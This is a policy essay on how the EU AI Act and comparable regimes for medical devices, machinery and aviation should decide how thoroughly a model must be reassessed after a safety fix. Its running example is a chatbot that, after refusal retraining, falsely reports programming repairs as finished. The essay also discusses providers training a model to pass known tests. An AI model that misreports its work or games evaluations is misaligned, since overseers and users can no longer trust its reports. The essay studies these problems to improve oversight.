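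If every safety fix triggered a review of the whole model, a provider that found a small weakness in March might leave it unfixed until the next major release in June, when it would have to pay for a review anyway. Or it might save up three fixes and release them together. Users would then wait longer for the first fix, and if the combined update caused a side effect, the provider would have more trouble working out which change caused it.

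*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry paper from 2025, makes a version of this argument. It objects to a proposal that providers update a transparency form for every new version of a model, because doing so for "every minor fine-tune could discourage safety improvements". It also warns that companies could avoid small safety modifications that would push a model over a computing threshold that triggers stricter duties. The paper probably came from Microsoft's German subsidiary, since the page listing it in the Lobbyregister (2026), the German parliament's register of lobbyists, has the same time stamp, to the second, as the subsidiary's register entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

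If a form can discourage a company from making a fix, a full assessment should discourage it more. But the paper gives no example of a fix that anyone delayed or abandoned, and its author had an interest in lighter duties. This effect is plausible for minor weaknesses that only the provider knows about, but much less plausible for the chatbot, because the AI Office has already found the problem and can restrict the model if the provider delays.

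Another unsigned industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, argues that requiring providers to assess every six months whether their safety measures were adequate and followed "will divert AI safety engineering and research resources towards producing redundant documentation". The complaint has some merit, because the staff who can test a chatbot for hidden failures are often the same people who would otherwise be repairing them. The paper proposed that providers update their reports only after major shifts in a model's risk profile, but the final Code kept six-monthly updates.

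The available cost figures do not support checking only the flagged risk. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The estimate covered models trained with between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and assumed the strictest rules then under discussion, which legislators did not pass. The organisation used it to argue for more demanding rules.

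That range is for building a model, whereas the incentive argument is about repeated fixes. If a provider paid the full amount again for each of ten fixes, the total would be between 0.7% and 13.4% of its investment. The true figure should be lower, because a provider can reuse its tests and procedures. The industry papers contain no competing estimate. Weeks of delay may also matter more to a provider than the cost.

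### What a narrow check rewards

A provider facing a narrow check has good reason to argue about how the problem is worded. "Help with cyberattacks" covers writing malicious code, choosing targets and avoiding detection. If the provider persuades the AI Office to describe the risk as "writing malicious code on request", it can fix that and leave the rest. The two sides often work out the description in talks, where the provider knows the model far better than the officials do. A poor description does less harm under a broader review, because the evaluators will look beyond it.

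The provider can also train for the test. It knows roughly which requests the chatbot failed and can train the model on thousands of similar ones until it scores well. The model may then refuse familiar phrasings but still answer unfamiliar ones. The AI Office can respond by writing new tests and keeping them secret, which is why Uuk supported the Office's power to have the provider's logging switched off.

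The trade associations opposed it. CCIA Europe argued that logs are essential for security and that disabling them could conflict with the provider's duty to protect its model. BSA proposed that the two sides agree on a logging protocol instead. These are reasonable security concerns, but secrecy matters more to the regulator under a narrow check than under a broad one, because a provider gains a great deal from learning the questions when the result depends on a single set of them.

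Uuk also asked for access to versions of a model without its safety mitigations. With that access, the AI Office could see whether the chatbot had lost the ability to plan an attack or had only learned to refuse. The final regulation does not explicitly mention such versions, though its list of possible kinds of access is not exhaustive. All these precautions make the cyber test more trustworthy, but none of them would reveal the hidden failures.

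### Relying on the provider's other duties

Defenders of the narrow check can point out that closing the regulator's case does not release the provider from its duties under Article 55, which cover any systemic risk that the fix created. On this account, the AI Office checks the one thing it has reason to doubt, and the provider, which has the model and the staff, handles any other risks.

The AI Office can learn about a provider that neglects this in several ways. It can request information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that such requests must warn of possible fines for false or incomplete answers. Employees and contractors can report a danger anonymously through the Office's whistleblower tool. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission if they suspect its provider has broken the rules. Ordinary users have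 less recourse, because the AI Act's general complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties, according to Help Net Security.

A software company that uses the chatbot to repair programs might well discover that some of the repairs never happened, but it might keep quiet. Uuk observes that such companies often depend on the provider commercially and may fear worse access, higher prices or loss of the service if they complain.

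The reply also assumes that the provider re-evaluates the model after a fix. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates companies' published safety policies, gave one provider 0% for specifying how often it evaluates its models. The company said only that it typically repeats evaluations as a model "nears or completes training", which need not include a fix made after release. This is one company's policy from before enforcement began. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the AI Act relatively vague about how providers should meet their safety duties, so a provider outside the Code could repeat very few evaluations and still claim to comply.

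The division of labour works well when a side effect is easy to notice and the provider has committed to a fresh assessment. If the retraining had made the chatbot refuse harmless programming questions, customers would have complained within days, and the AI Office would have lost little by checking only the cyber risk. The arrangement is close to its worst when failures are hidden, because a user who believes the program works has nothing to report. A lack of complaints and incident reports would therefore be poor evidence that the model was honest.

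If a narrow check is safe because the provider has continuing duties, the Commission must be able to enforce those duties when a new risk appears. Closing the cyber case can then protect the provider from a second dispute over the same cyber evidence, but it cannot count as approval of the retrained chatbot as a whole.

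## The case for reassessing the whole model after every fix

If closing the cyber case does not approve the retrained chatbot as a whole, someone still has to examine all of it. On the broadest of the four views, the provider must do this after every fix, starting with a new list of what could go wrong. Each fix changes the product, so the previous assessment describes an earlier version. The engineers who designed the fix were concentrating on the flagged risk and are likely to miss a different kind of hazard. If the provider reuses its old list of risks, it will test the new model only for problems it had already identified.

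The main support for reassessing the whole model after every fix comes from outside AI. Makers of medical devices, machines and aircraft have long seen some safety measures cause harm, and regulators have written rules in response.

### What device makers must check after a fix

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, sometimes delivers too much. The manufacturer adds software that stops the pump when the flow sensor's reading is too high. Overdoses become rarer, but a faulty sensor can now stop the pump while a patient depends on the drug.

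ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices (ISO, 2019), covers cases where reducing one risk creates another. It defines risk much as the AI Act does. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each, decides which risks are unacceptable and takes measures to reduce them. A narrow check would end after the next step, in which the manufacturer verifies that each measure is in place and works, and evaluates the remaining risk.

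Clause 7.5 of the standard also requires the manufacturer to review whether the measure has introduced new hazards or altered the risks already on the list. For the pump, this review should identify the interrupted drug supply as a new hazard. It might also show that air in the line has become a greater risk, because the new software sets off so many alarms that nurses miss the warnings.

Once every measure is in place, clause 8 of ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to judge the overall residual risk by weighing all the remaining risks together against the benefits of using the device. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) explains that several small risks, each acceptable, can combine into an unexpectedly large one. If the overall risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer can add measures, change the device or restrict its intended use.

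The standard supports the broadest view less than it first seems to. New or increased risks go back to the estimation step, not to the beginning of the process. A note to clause 5.1 also allows a more limited analysis when the manufacturer is changing an existing device that it already knows well. So the pump's maker must check for any new or increased risks after each fix, but it need not repeat all its earlier work. Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice is stricter, because its new round starts with risk identification.

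The duty continues after sale, when clause 10 requires the manufacturer to actively collect information about the device in use and, if that information is relevant to safety, decide whether to reassess known risks or assess new ones. If the chatbot were a medical device, the results of the unrequested test that revealed the hidden failures would count as such information, whoever ran it.

### When a modified machine needs a new assessment

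The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change, made after the machine is on the market or in use, that meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
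- The new or increased risk calls for further protection, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a factory owner installs software that makes a robot arm move faster, and the arm now needs a light barrier connected to its safety controls. The owner takes on the manufacturer's duties for that machine and must carry out the required conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a product meets the rules) and declare on its own responsibility that the machine complies. If the robot is part of a production line and the change affects only the robot's safety, the duties cover only the robot.

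The test depends on how the change affects safety, so a modification meant to make the machine safer can still count as substantial. This supports the broad view, because the owner cannot know whether a change has created a new hazard without looking for one. But the other two conditions narrow the test a great deal by excluding new hazards that need no further protection of the listed kinds and changes the manufacturer planned. A chatbot provider that plans its own retraining could argue that a test worded like this would never apply to it.

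### The FDA's questions about software changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s guidance for manufacturers that change their own software is closer to the chatbot's situation. Before selling many kinds of medical device, a manufacturer must submit a 510(k), a notification intended to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. It must submit another for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is not binding, explains how to judge whether a software change requires a new submission.

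The FDA's first principle is the most useful one for advocates of broad reassessment. A change intended to significantly affect safety, for example by mitigating a known risk or responding to injuries, probably needs a new submission, even though the expected effect is good. This gives little support to the industry groups that want lighter treatment for safety fixes.

For other changes, the manufacturer works through four questions:

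- Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or device? If so, it probably needs no new submission.
- Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? Again, probably no submission, though the manufacturer should still evaluate the effects.
- Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or does preventing such harm require a new or changed safeguard? If so, a submission is probably necessary.
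- Could it significantly affect how well the device performs its medical function? If so, a submission is again probably necessary.

The first question lets security patches skip the other questions, provided the manufacturer does the analysis and testing needed to make sure that the patch does not affect safety or effectiveness. If the manufacturer learns of an unintended effect, it must go on to the other questions. The chatbot's provider could not easily use a similar exemption, because the FDA's covers changes that protect the device and its information, whereas the refusal training stops the model from helping people attack others. Even if the exemption applied at first, discovering the hidden failures would end it. The exemption's weakness is that a manufacturer may not learn of an effect it never tested for.

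Two other parts of the guidance would be worth copying for AI models. The manufacturer must compare each changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, not with the version before the latest change, so that small changes cannot add up to a large one unnoticed. The FDA also warns that unintended effects are more likely in software without clear boundaries between its parts than in software with a planned, modular structure, and a chatbot's parameters are an extreme case of the former.

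A new 510(k) is still not a full reassessment, because the law allows the FDA to request only the minimum information it needs to decide whether the device is equivalent. The agency can also approve some future changes in advance.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

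MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the vane wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software pushed the nose down in normal flight. When the pilots corrected this, MCAS could reset and do it again. The US aviation regulator later listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues on its list (FAA, 2021). Boeing had also increased the maximum stabiliser movement per activation during development, from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

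On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the regulator ordered a flight manual change with instructions for crews on what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself, according to the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019). This second fix left the software unchanged. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported. Regulators then grounded the aircraft.

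After a long official review, the regulator approved the MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing certificate, because it was the twelfth aircraft derived from the original 737 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, 2020). Such reviews focus on what has changed since the earlier model. MCAS was one of the changes, but an international panel found that nobody had evaluated it as a complete, integrated function during certification (AVweb, *Review Panel*). The danger came from a combination of one bad sensor, repeated commands and a surprised crew. Boeing had also made faulty assumptions about how pilots unfamiliar with MCAS would cope (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

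The MCAS case is good evidence that a mitigation can be more dangerous than the problem it addresses, and that reviewers can miss the danger if they check its parts separately. It is weaker evidence for a legal duty to review more widely. Insurance Journal (2019) reported the panel's findings that the regulator had assigned too few specialists, who knew too little about MCAS, and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees authorized to approve design changes. A wider review with the same staff and pressures might also have missed the fault.

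### CrowdStrike's security update

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches a company's computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows machines a small configuration file to help the software recognise a newly observed attack technique. The file contained a rule that used 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software looked for the missing input, it read memory outside the permitted area. Because the software ran in the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer.

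The CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million systems, according to *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article by the AI governance organisation The Future Society. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed could not start up properly, and staff had to repair them by hand.

CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule months earlier, and previous files of the same type had worked, but none of those files had needed the twenty-first input. An automatic checker then passed the new file based on the false assumption that the program would supply all 21 inputs. The company later acknowledged that it had relied on these earlier successes and promised to release such files in stages.

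CrowdStrike's security update was too small to count as new software, but it did enormous damage in a way unrelated to the attack it was meant to detect. A check limited to the flagged risk would have tested only whether the file detected the new technique, and the file could have passed. But CrowdStrike could have prevented the crash without reassessing its whole product. Installing the file on a few ordinary computers first would have revealed the fault within minutes, whereas a new analysis of every risk on paper might have repeated the false assumption in the original check.

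A staged release would protect the chatbot's users less, because it limits the damage only from faults that somebody notices. This limitation is a better argument for broad testing than the CrowdStrike case.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

The pump's manufacturer knows what its pump is for, so it can list the patients, drugs and settings, work out how the device might hurt someone, and test it under those conditions. It then has an assessed version to compare later ones with. By contrast, a chatbot's users may ask it to write a contract, diagnose a rash or run a company's servers, and the provider did not choose most of these uses.

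Schnurr (2026) argues in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the test of substantial modification does not carry over unchanged to general-purpose systems. The AI Act has its own version of the test for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems undergo a conformity assessment for a stated purpose. General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment, so a regulator may have no clear starting point for judging whether an update departs from what the provider originally assessed.

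Frontier AI also lacks an agreed measure of acceptable harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and treat these as a substitute for the likelihood and severity of harm. Many also judge a model's added risk against a baseline they choose, such as their previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves with every release, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic.

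The FDA's rule on comparisons suggests a partial solution to this last problem. A provider could keep the last version of its chatbot that it had fully assessed and compare every retrained version with it. Signatories of the Code could identify this baseline in the Model Report they send to the AI Office. It would be a weaker baseline than a cleared device, since the AI Office receives the report but does not certify the model. It would still prevent a provider from comparing each update only with the one before.

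The missing purpose is harder to deal with. A provider that does not know all the uses of its model cannot assume that a fix will have side effects in only a few of them, so it has more reason than a pump maker to look widely. But not knowing the uses also makes it unclear when the reassessment is complete. A pump maker can finish reassessing the whole device because the device has a specification, whereas a model provider can finish only if someone decides in advance which risks and tests a whole-model reassessment must cover.

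Even a thorough reassessment of the model could miss harm that arises elsewhere. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital that uses AI systems from different companies. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first company recalibrates its system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system, though unchanged, may then perform worse because the scores it receives differ from those its maker validated it for. The first company could test its own product for months without discovering this. The same situation is common for a chatbot built into hundreds of other companies' products.

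### Who wants broad reassessment, and whether it would be real

Among existing AI rules, Measure 4.2 of the Code comes closest to requiring a full new assessment after a fix. The Future Society wants much closer oversight of updates, but it does not call for reassessing the whole model after every fix. Its article notes that significant changes to aircraft, bridges and medical devices require rigorous testing, and it calls for comprehensive risk assessments when an update expands a model's capabilities, adds features or takes the model to a new platform. It asks regulators only to encourage safety enhancements, and argues that the assessment need not start from scratch if an update neither increases capabilities nor weakens safety features.

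That exemption assumes the point in dispute. Until someone ran the test that no one had requested, the retrained chatbot appeared to qualify, because it had gained no new abilities and refused dangerous requests more often. The FDA's approach is sounder here because it treats the intention to reduce a serious risk as a reason to look more closely.

The burden of full reassessments seems to depend heavily on what triggers them. The usual practical objection is that models change too often. The Future Society counted hundreds of updates to leading providers' models in 2024, and reviewers who had to reassess the model fully after each one could end up copying the previous review. But of the 143 changelog entries it examined from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025, only 4.8% concentrated on improving safety and security. That is about seven updates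 from five companies in some 16 months, and a full reassessment after each would have been quite manageable.

That number understates how many reviews would be needed, for two reasons. First, changelogs leave out changes that providers do not announce. Second, it would be odd to require a full review when a provider makes its model safer but not when it makes the model more powerful. The same study found that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, and including those brings the total to about 94 reviews, or somewhat more than one a month for each company. There are more models and updates now, so the current figure is probably higher.

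Companies may object to a wider duty to reassess models, as they did with medical devices. In 2011 the FDA issued draft guidance on when changes to a device require a new submission. According to the National Law Review, the resulting uproar led Congress to order the agency to withdraw the draft and start over. Although the objections do not prove that the draft was wrong, they suggest that a regulator demanding much more frequent reviews will need strong political support or evidence that the reviews find problems.

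Frequent reviews may also be superficial. Under ISO 14971, compliance with almost every requirement "is checked by inspection" of the manufacturer's documents, so a company can meet much of the standard on paper. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, it depended on Boeing's work and had too few specialists to question it. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) describes the FAA as having "limited involvement" and inadequate awareness of what MCAS did. The AI Office's small safety team would face a similar difficulty if every large provider sent it a complete reassessment each month.

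A defender of broad reassessment can reply that regulators should require better evidence rather than narrow the search. After the refusal training, the provider could run a broad set of tests on both the old and the new chatbot and send the AI Office the raw results, including those from tests unrelated to cyberattacks. The provider could not copy these results from last month's report, and a small team could check them by rerunning a sample of the tests. But the tests would reveal the hidden failures only if they included a long task that the chatbot was likely to fail, and an evaluator compared the chatbot's report with the work it had actually done.

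## The case for scaling reassessment to the change

On the third of the four views, the depth of reassessment should match the likely effect of the update. Running a broad set of tests on both versions of the chatbot makes more sense after a retraining that may have altered every parameter than after the provider corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt. Samwald and colleagues lean this way in the Code of Practice, where they call for scrutiny in proportion to systemic risk.

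Scaling reassessment to the change is difficult because somebody has to estimate an update's effect before running the tests that would measure it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, discuss a similar problem for companies that modify other companies' models. To decide which companies the rules apply to, a regulator can use a specific criterion, such as the amount of computing power a modification takes, or a general one, such as whether the company has reason to believe the modification has raised a risk to an unacceptable level. Specific criteria are predictable but need frequent updating as techniques change, while general criteria last longer but leave companies unsure whether the rules apply to them.

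### The "similarly safe or safer" test

The Code contains a general criterion of this kind. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a given systemic risk, the provider can skip some of the work on that risk, including having independent outside evaluators test the model for it.

A reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication, or have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and that the provider reported to the AI Office. The provider must know the model well, which the Code assumes for its own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable. The model under review then has to meet three conditions in Appendix 2.2:

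- After identifying risks, the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the risk could arise.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), the model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
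- The provider knows of no difference between the models, including in propensities and safety mitigations, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and it has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The old chatbot is the obvious reference for the retrained one, but it cannot be the reference for cyber offence because the AI Office has just found that it gives attackers too much help. It may not be usable at all, because the condition on reference models refers to "the systemic risks stemming from the model", not just the risk being compared. On that reading, a provider could never use a version with a serious known fault as the reference for the version that repairs it. The provider would reply that the Code applies the test one risk at a time, so a cyber problem does not disqualify the old chatbot as a reference for loss of control.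 The wording allows either reading. It is also unclear whether the test covers updates, since the appendix compares two models and the Commission's guidelines treat all versions of the chatbot as one model.

Suppose the AI Office accepts the provider's reading, and the provider applies the test to loss of control before anyone has discovered the hidden failures. Its engineers taught the model to refuse cyber requests and see no reason this would make it harder to control. The benchmarks show no new abilities, and nobody knows of any change in how the model reports on its work. The chatbot passes, and the provider does not have to bring in the outside evaluators who might have run the missing test.

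The benchmark condition is also badly suited to propensities. A lower score is reassuring on a benchmark of skill at planning an attack but a warning on a benchmark of honesty, and a literal reading of the condition would count both as a pass. The drafters evidently had capabilities in mind. The condition on known differences does cover propensities, but only those that the provider has noticed.

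Once the provider has the result of the unrequested test, it can no longer pass so easily. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for uncertainty, including missing information about the reference model. A provider that had not run the same test on the old version could therefore hardly claim that the two were equally safe, even though the result does not prove that failures have become more common.

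One clear merit of testing each risk separately is that a large improvement in cyber safety cannot make up for a worse result on loss of control. The provider must also apply the test to each risk for which it wants the exemption, including risks the fix was not meant to affect. But the test relies throughout on what the provider foresees and knows, so it works much better for expected side effects than for surprises.

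### Sorting updates by type

A simpler approach is to sort updates into types and set the depth of review for each. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* recommends this based on The Future Society's study of 143 changelog entries. The researchers sorted the entries into eight types and linked each type to the sources of systemic risk named in the AI Act and the Code. They judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, including those that add features or extend a model to more users.

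They also found that updated models scored an average of 10.2% higher than the original releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning. These figures measure performance, and the article reports no comparable measurements of risk. The 61.1% is therefore the share of updates that looked capable of raising risk. Under the article's proposal, the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones would get a comprehensive assessment, even though it may not have changed the model's answers.

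The article also proposes a simplified assessment, or none, for minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools. A regulator could apply much of the article's scheme by reading changelogs, but these mostly describe what the developer meant to do. The article cites a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it had made the model flatter users. OpenAI did not intend this effect, so a description of the update's purpose would not have revealed it.

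Regulators can sensibly encourage safety updates by helping providers to release them quickly, but reviewing them less would be a mistake, because a "safety" label shows only what the provider intended. Exempting these updates would avoid few reviews, since only about seven of the 143 updates concentrated on safety, and those reviews are the most likely to show whether fixes cause harm. An exemption would also give providers a reason to describe more of their updates as safety work.

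Schnurr suggests that guidance on high-risk AI systems sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the arrangements for human oversight. The guidance could also list examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. Under this approach, the refusal training is a change to the model, whatever its purpose, and a new filter is a change to the safeguards that may also need review.

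The location of a change gives a regulator some idea of how many behaviours it could affect. Retraining can alter any behaviour, while a filter on answers can affect only what reaches the user. But location is a poor guide to the size of the effect. One line in the system prompt telling the chatbot to always sound confident about finished work might cause more hidden failures than a week of refusal training.

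### Measuring how much behaviour has changed

A provider could instead measure the difference between the two versions. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* proposes two ways to do this. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, to help decide when a modified model should legally count as a new one. The same measures could help decide how thorough a review should be.

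One measure compares capability profiles. Evaluators estimate the model's level in four broad cognitive domains, based on how difficult a task it can manage in each. They do this before and after the update and add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

d = |a<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>1</sub>| + |a<sub>2</sub> − b<sub>2</sub>| + |a<sub>3</sub> − b<sub>3</sub>| + |a<sub>4</sub> − b<sub>4</sub>|

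Here a is the old model's level in a domain and b is the new model's. If the old chatbot's levels were 4.0, 3.5, 5.0 and 4.5, and the retrained one's were 4.0, 3.4, 5.0 and 4.3, the distance would be 0.3. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because it can track a series of updates. If each update moves the same capabilities further in the same direction, the distances add up to the total change.

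The other measure compares individual answers. Both versions take the same multiple-choice tests, and the evaluators record how much probability each version assigns to each option. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

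A κ of 1 means the two versions always choose the same answer with full confidence, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. Suppose each version gets 80% of four-option questions right and always puts all its probability on one option. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for both being right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 for both choosing the same wrong answer, or about 0.65. If they actually give the same answer to 95% of the questions, κ is about 0.86.

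The two measures can give quite different results. An updated model might get different questions wrong but be just as capable overall. It might also answer every easy question as before and improve only on the hardest. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for general-purpose models because they capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of benchmark.

Both measures would probably miss the chatbot's hidden failures. The chatbot's abilities may not have changed, and a multiple-choice test contains no long task for it to fail and then misreport. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave it to future work. Until someone develops one, regulators have good reason to do a deep review when an update scores high on these measures,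 but not to do a light one just because it scores low.

It is also hard to say what counts as high. A threshold of zero would be useless, because a model whose answers vary at random can differ even from itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a number. They consider it mainly a policy choice that would benefit from data on how many modified models would exceed each threshold, which they did not have. Even with those data, a distance of 0.3 would not correspond to any particular amount of harm. The sum treats a lost ability like a gained one, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks would welcome a model losing the ability to help with them.

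### Computing power and a scan for consequences

Testing every update this way takes effort, so a regulator may prefer a measure that is easier to count, and the usual candidate is computing power. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a rule that the AI Office proposed for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company would become a provider itself if the modification used at least a third of the computing power that went into the original model. The Commission's guidelines kept the one-third figure as an indicative criterion. The rule does not apply to the chatbot's provider, which remains responsible for its own model whatever it changes.

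The one-third figure would be a nearly useless guide to how deeply that provider should reassess its updates. If the chatbot took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, an update would have to use 10<sup>25</sup>, the total training compute at which the AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. Refusal training would normally use a tiny fraction of that. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways of improving a finished model with little compute, in which further training typically used less than 1% as much as the original training. Most of the techniques studied improved benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A new system prompt or filter may require no training.

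A lower threshold would catch more updates, but the same amount of computing can have very different effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that it is much harder to add skills to a model than to remove them. They propose experiments on each common method of modification. Researchers could, for example, store a model's parameters at 8, 6 and then 4 bits of precision and check whether the reduction reliably predicts how much the capability profile changes. A threshold for that method would be justified only if it did.

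Hacker and Holweg would combine the compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a short structured assessment of what could go wrong. They take it from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by their severity, how often they occur and how hard they are to detect. A modification would count as substantial if it crossed the compute threshold or if the scan revealed a major risk. The scan makes it possible to judge changes that involve no training. For example, it should find a major risk if someone connects a model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency, but will usually find nothing serious if a company connects the same model to its ordinary archive.

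A competent scan of the refusal training would probably list attackers who reword their requests and harmless questions that the chatbot now refuses. False reports about finished work would rank high if they were listed, because users can't easily detect them, but the engineers who designed the fix may not think of them.

Hacker and Holweg designed the scan for companies that often lack the means to test a modified model fully. The chatbot's provider has the means, so it should use the scan to choose additional tests, not to avoid testing. Hacker and Holweg also suggest keeping the base model for comparison.

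Their definition of a substantial change is less helpful. They say that one substantially increased risk is enough to make a change substantial, but also that a change can be insubstantial if it reduces several risks and increases only one, provided the reduced risks matter most for the intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose by which to decide which risks matter most.

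### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can also judge a class of updates before the company makes any of them. A 2022 change in US law allows medical device manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA along with the device. Under the agency's guidance on devices that use AI, the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission.

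The AI Act has a narrower equivalent for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the initial conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Schnurr notes that these changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

A plan for the chatbot might allow the provider to retrain its refusals using a stated method and a limited number of examples. The provider would have to run an agreed set of tests on the old and new versions, and hold back the release if any result crossed a limit. It could then release an urgent fix within days, and both sides would have settled the tests before any result was in dispute. But the AI Office does not license models, so the plan would be a commitment by the provider, without the legal effect of an FDA authorisation.

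The plan also could not guarantee how the model would behave after retraining. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no way to calculate in advance how far a given amount of further training can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. A device that produces a single risk score has a limited range of outputs to check, whereas a chatbot can produce almost any text.

Even a device maker that follows its plan exactly can cause harm elsewhere. Schnurr's hypothetical hospital, mentioned earlier, has four AI systems from different companies, and each has passed its own conformity assessment:

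- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm sooner for those in A's high-risk class.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, using C's estimate of whether a patient will get worse.

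A pre-declared plan covers the recalibration that makes system A more accurate for elderly patients, so the update probably does not count as a substantial modification. The better estimates could move some of these patients from the high-risk class to a lower one. System C would then need clearer signs of trouble to raise an alarm for them, although its maker chose the alarm levels when such patients still counted as high-risk. If C also underestimates their chance of getting worse, D may recommend discharging them too early, even though nobody has changed C or D.

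Every measure discussed so far has trouble with this case, because the update to system A is small, beneficial and planned. Somebody would have to test the four systems together to catch the problem, but no single provider is in charge of all four. The example is invented, and Schnurr gives no figures on how often such failures happen.

Schnurr still recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the rules on substantial modification. The series of papers containing this recommendation received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, although Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the content. To prevent gradual drift, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Such a check might detect that system A had changed a lot from its original version, but would not detect that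 a single update had disrupted system C.

Advance notice would help more. According to Schnurr, the AI Act contains little about how companies should tell each other about modifications. If A's provider had to warn the makers of connected systems and keep the old version available for a while, those makers could test their products before switching. The chatbot's provider could also warn its business customers, but it could not safely keep the old version running while that version still helped attackers.

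### Supervising the developer as a whole

All these proposals require someone to decide which updates matter. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favor regulating the developer rather than its individual models. The law might apply, for example, to any company that spends more than a billion dollars a year on AI research and development.

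They argue that no definition of a new model works well, because developers create models by retraining, combining and extending existing ones. A strict definition would require significant disclosures after every small adjustment, while a looser one could miss changes that create serious risk. They propose instead that a developer report at regular intervals whether it has discovered major new capabilities or dangerous new propensities in any of its models, and what tests it used. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model.

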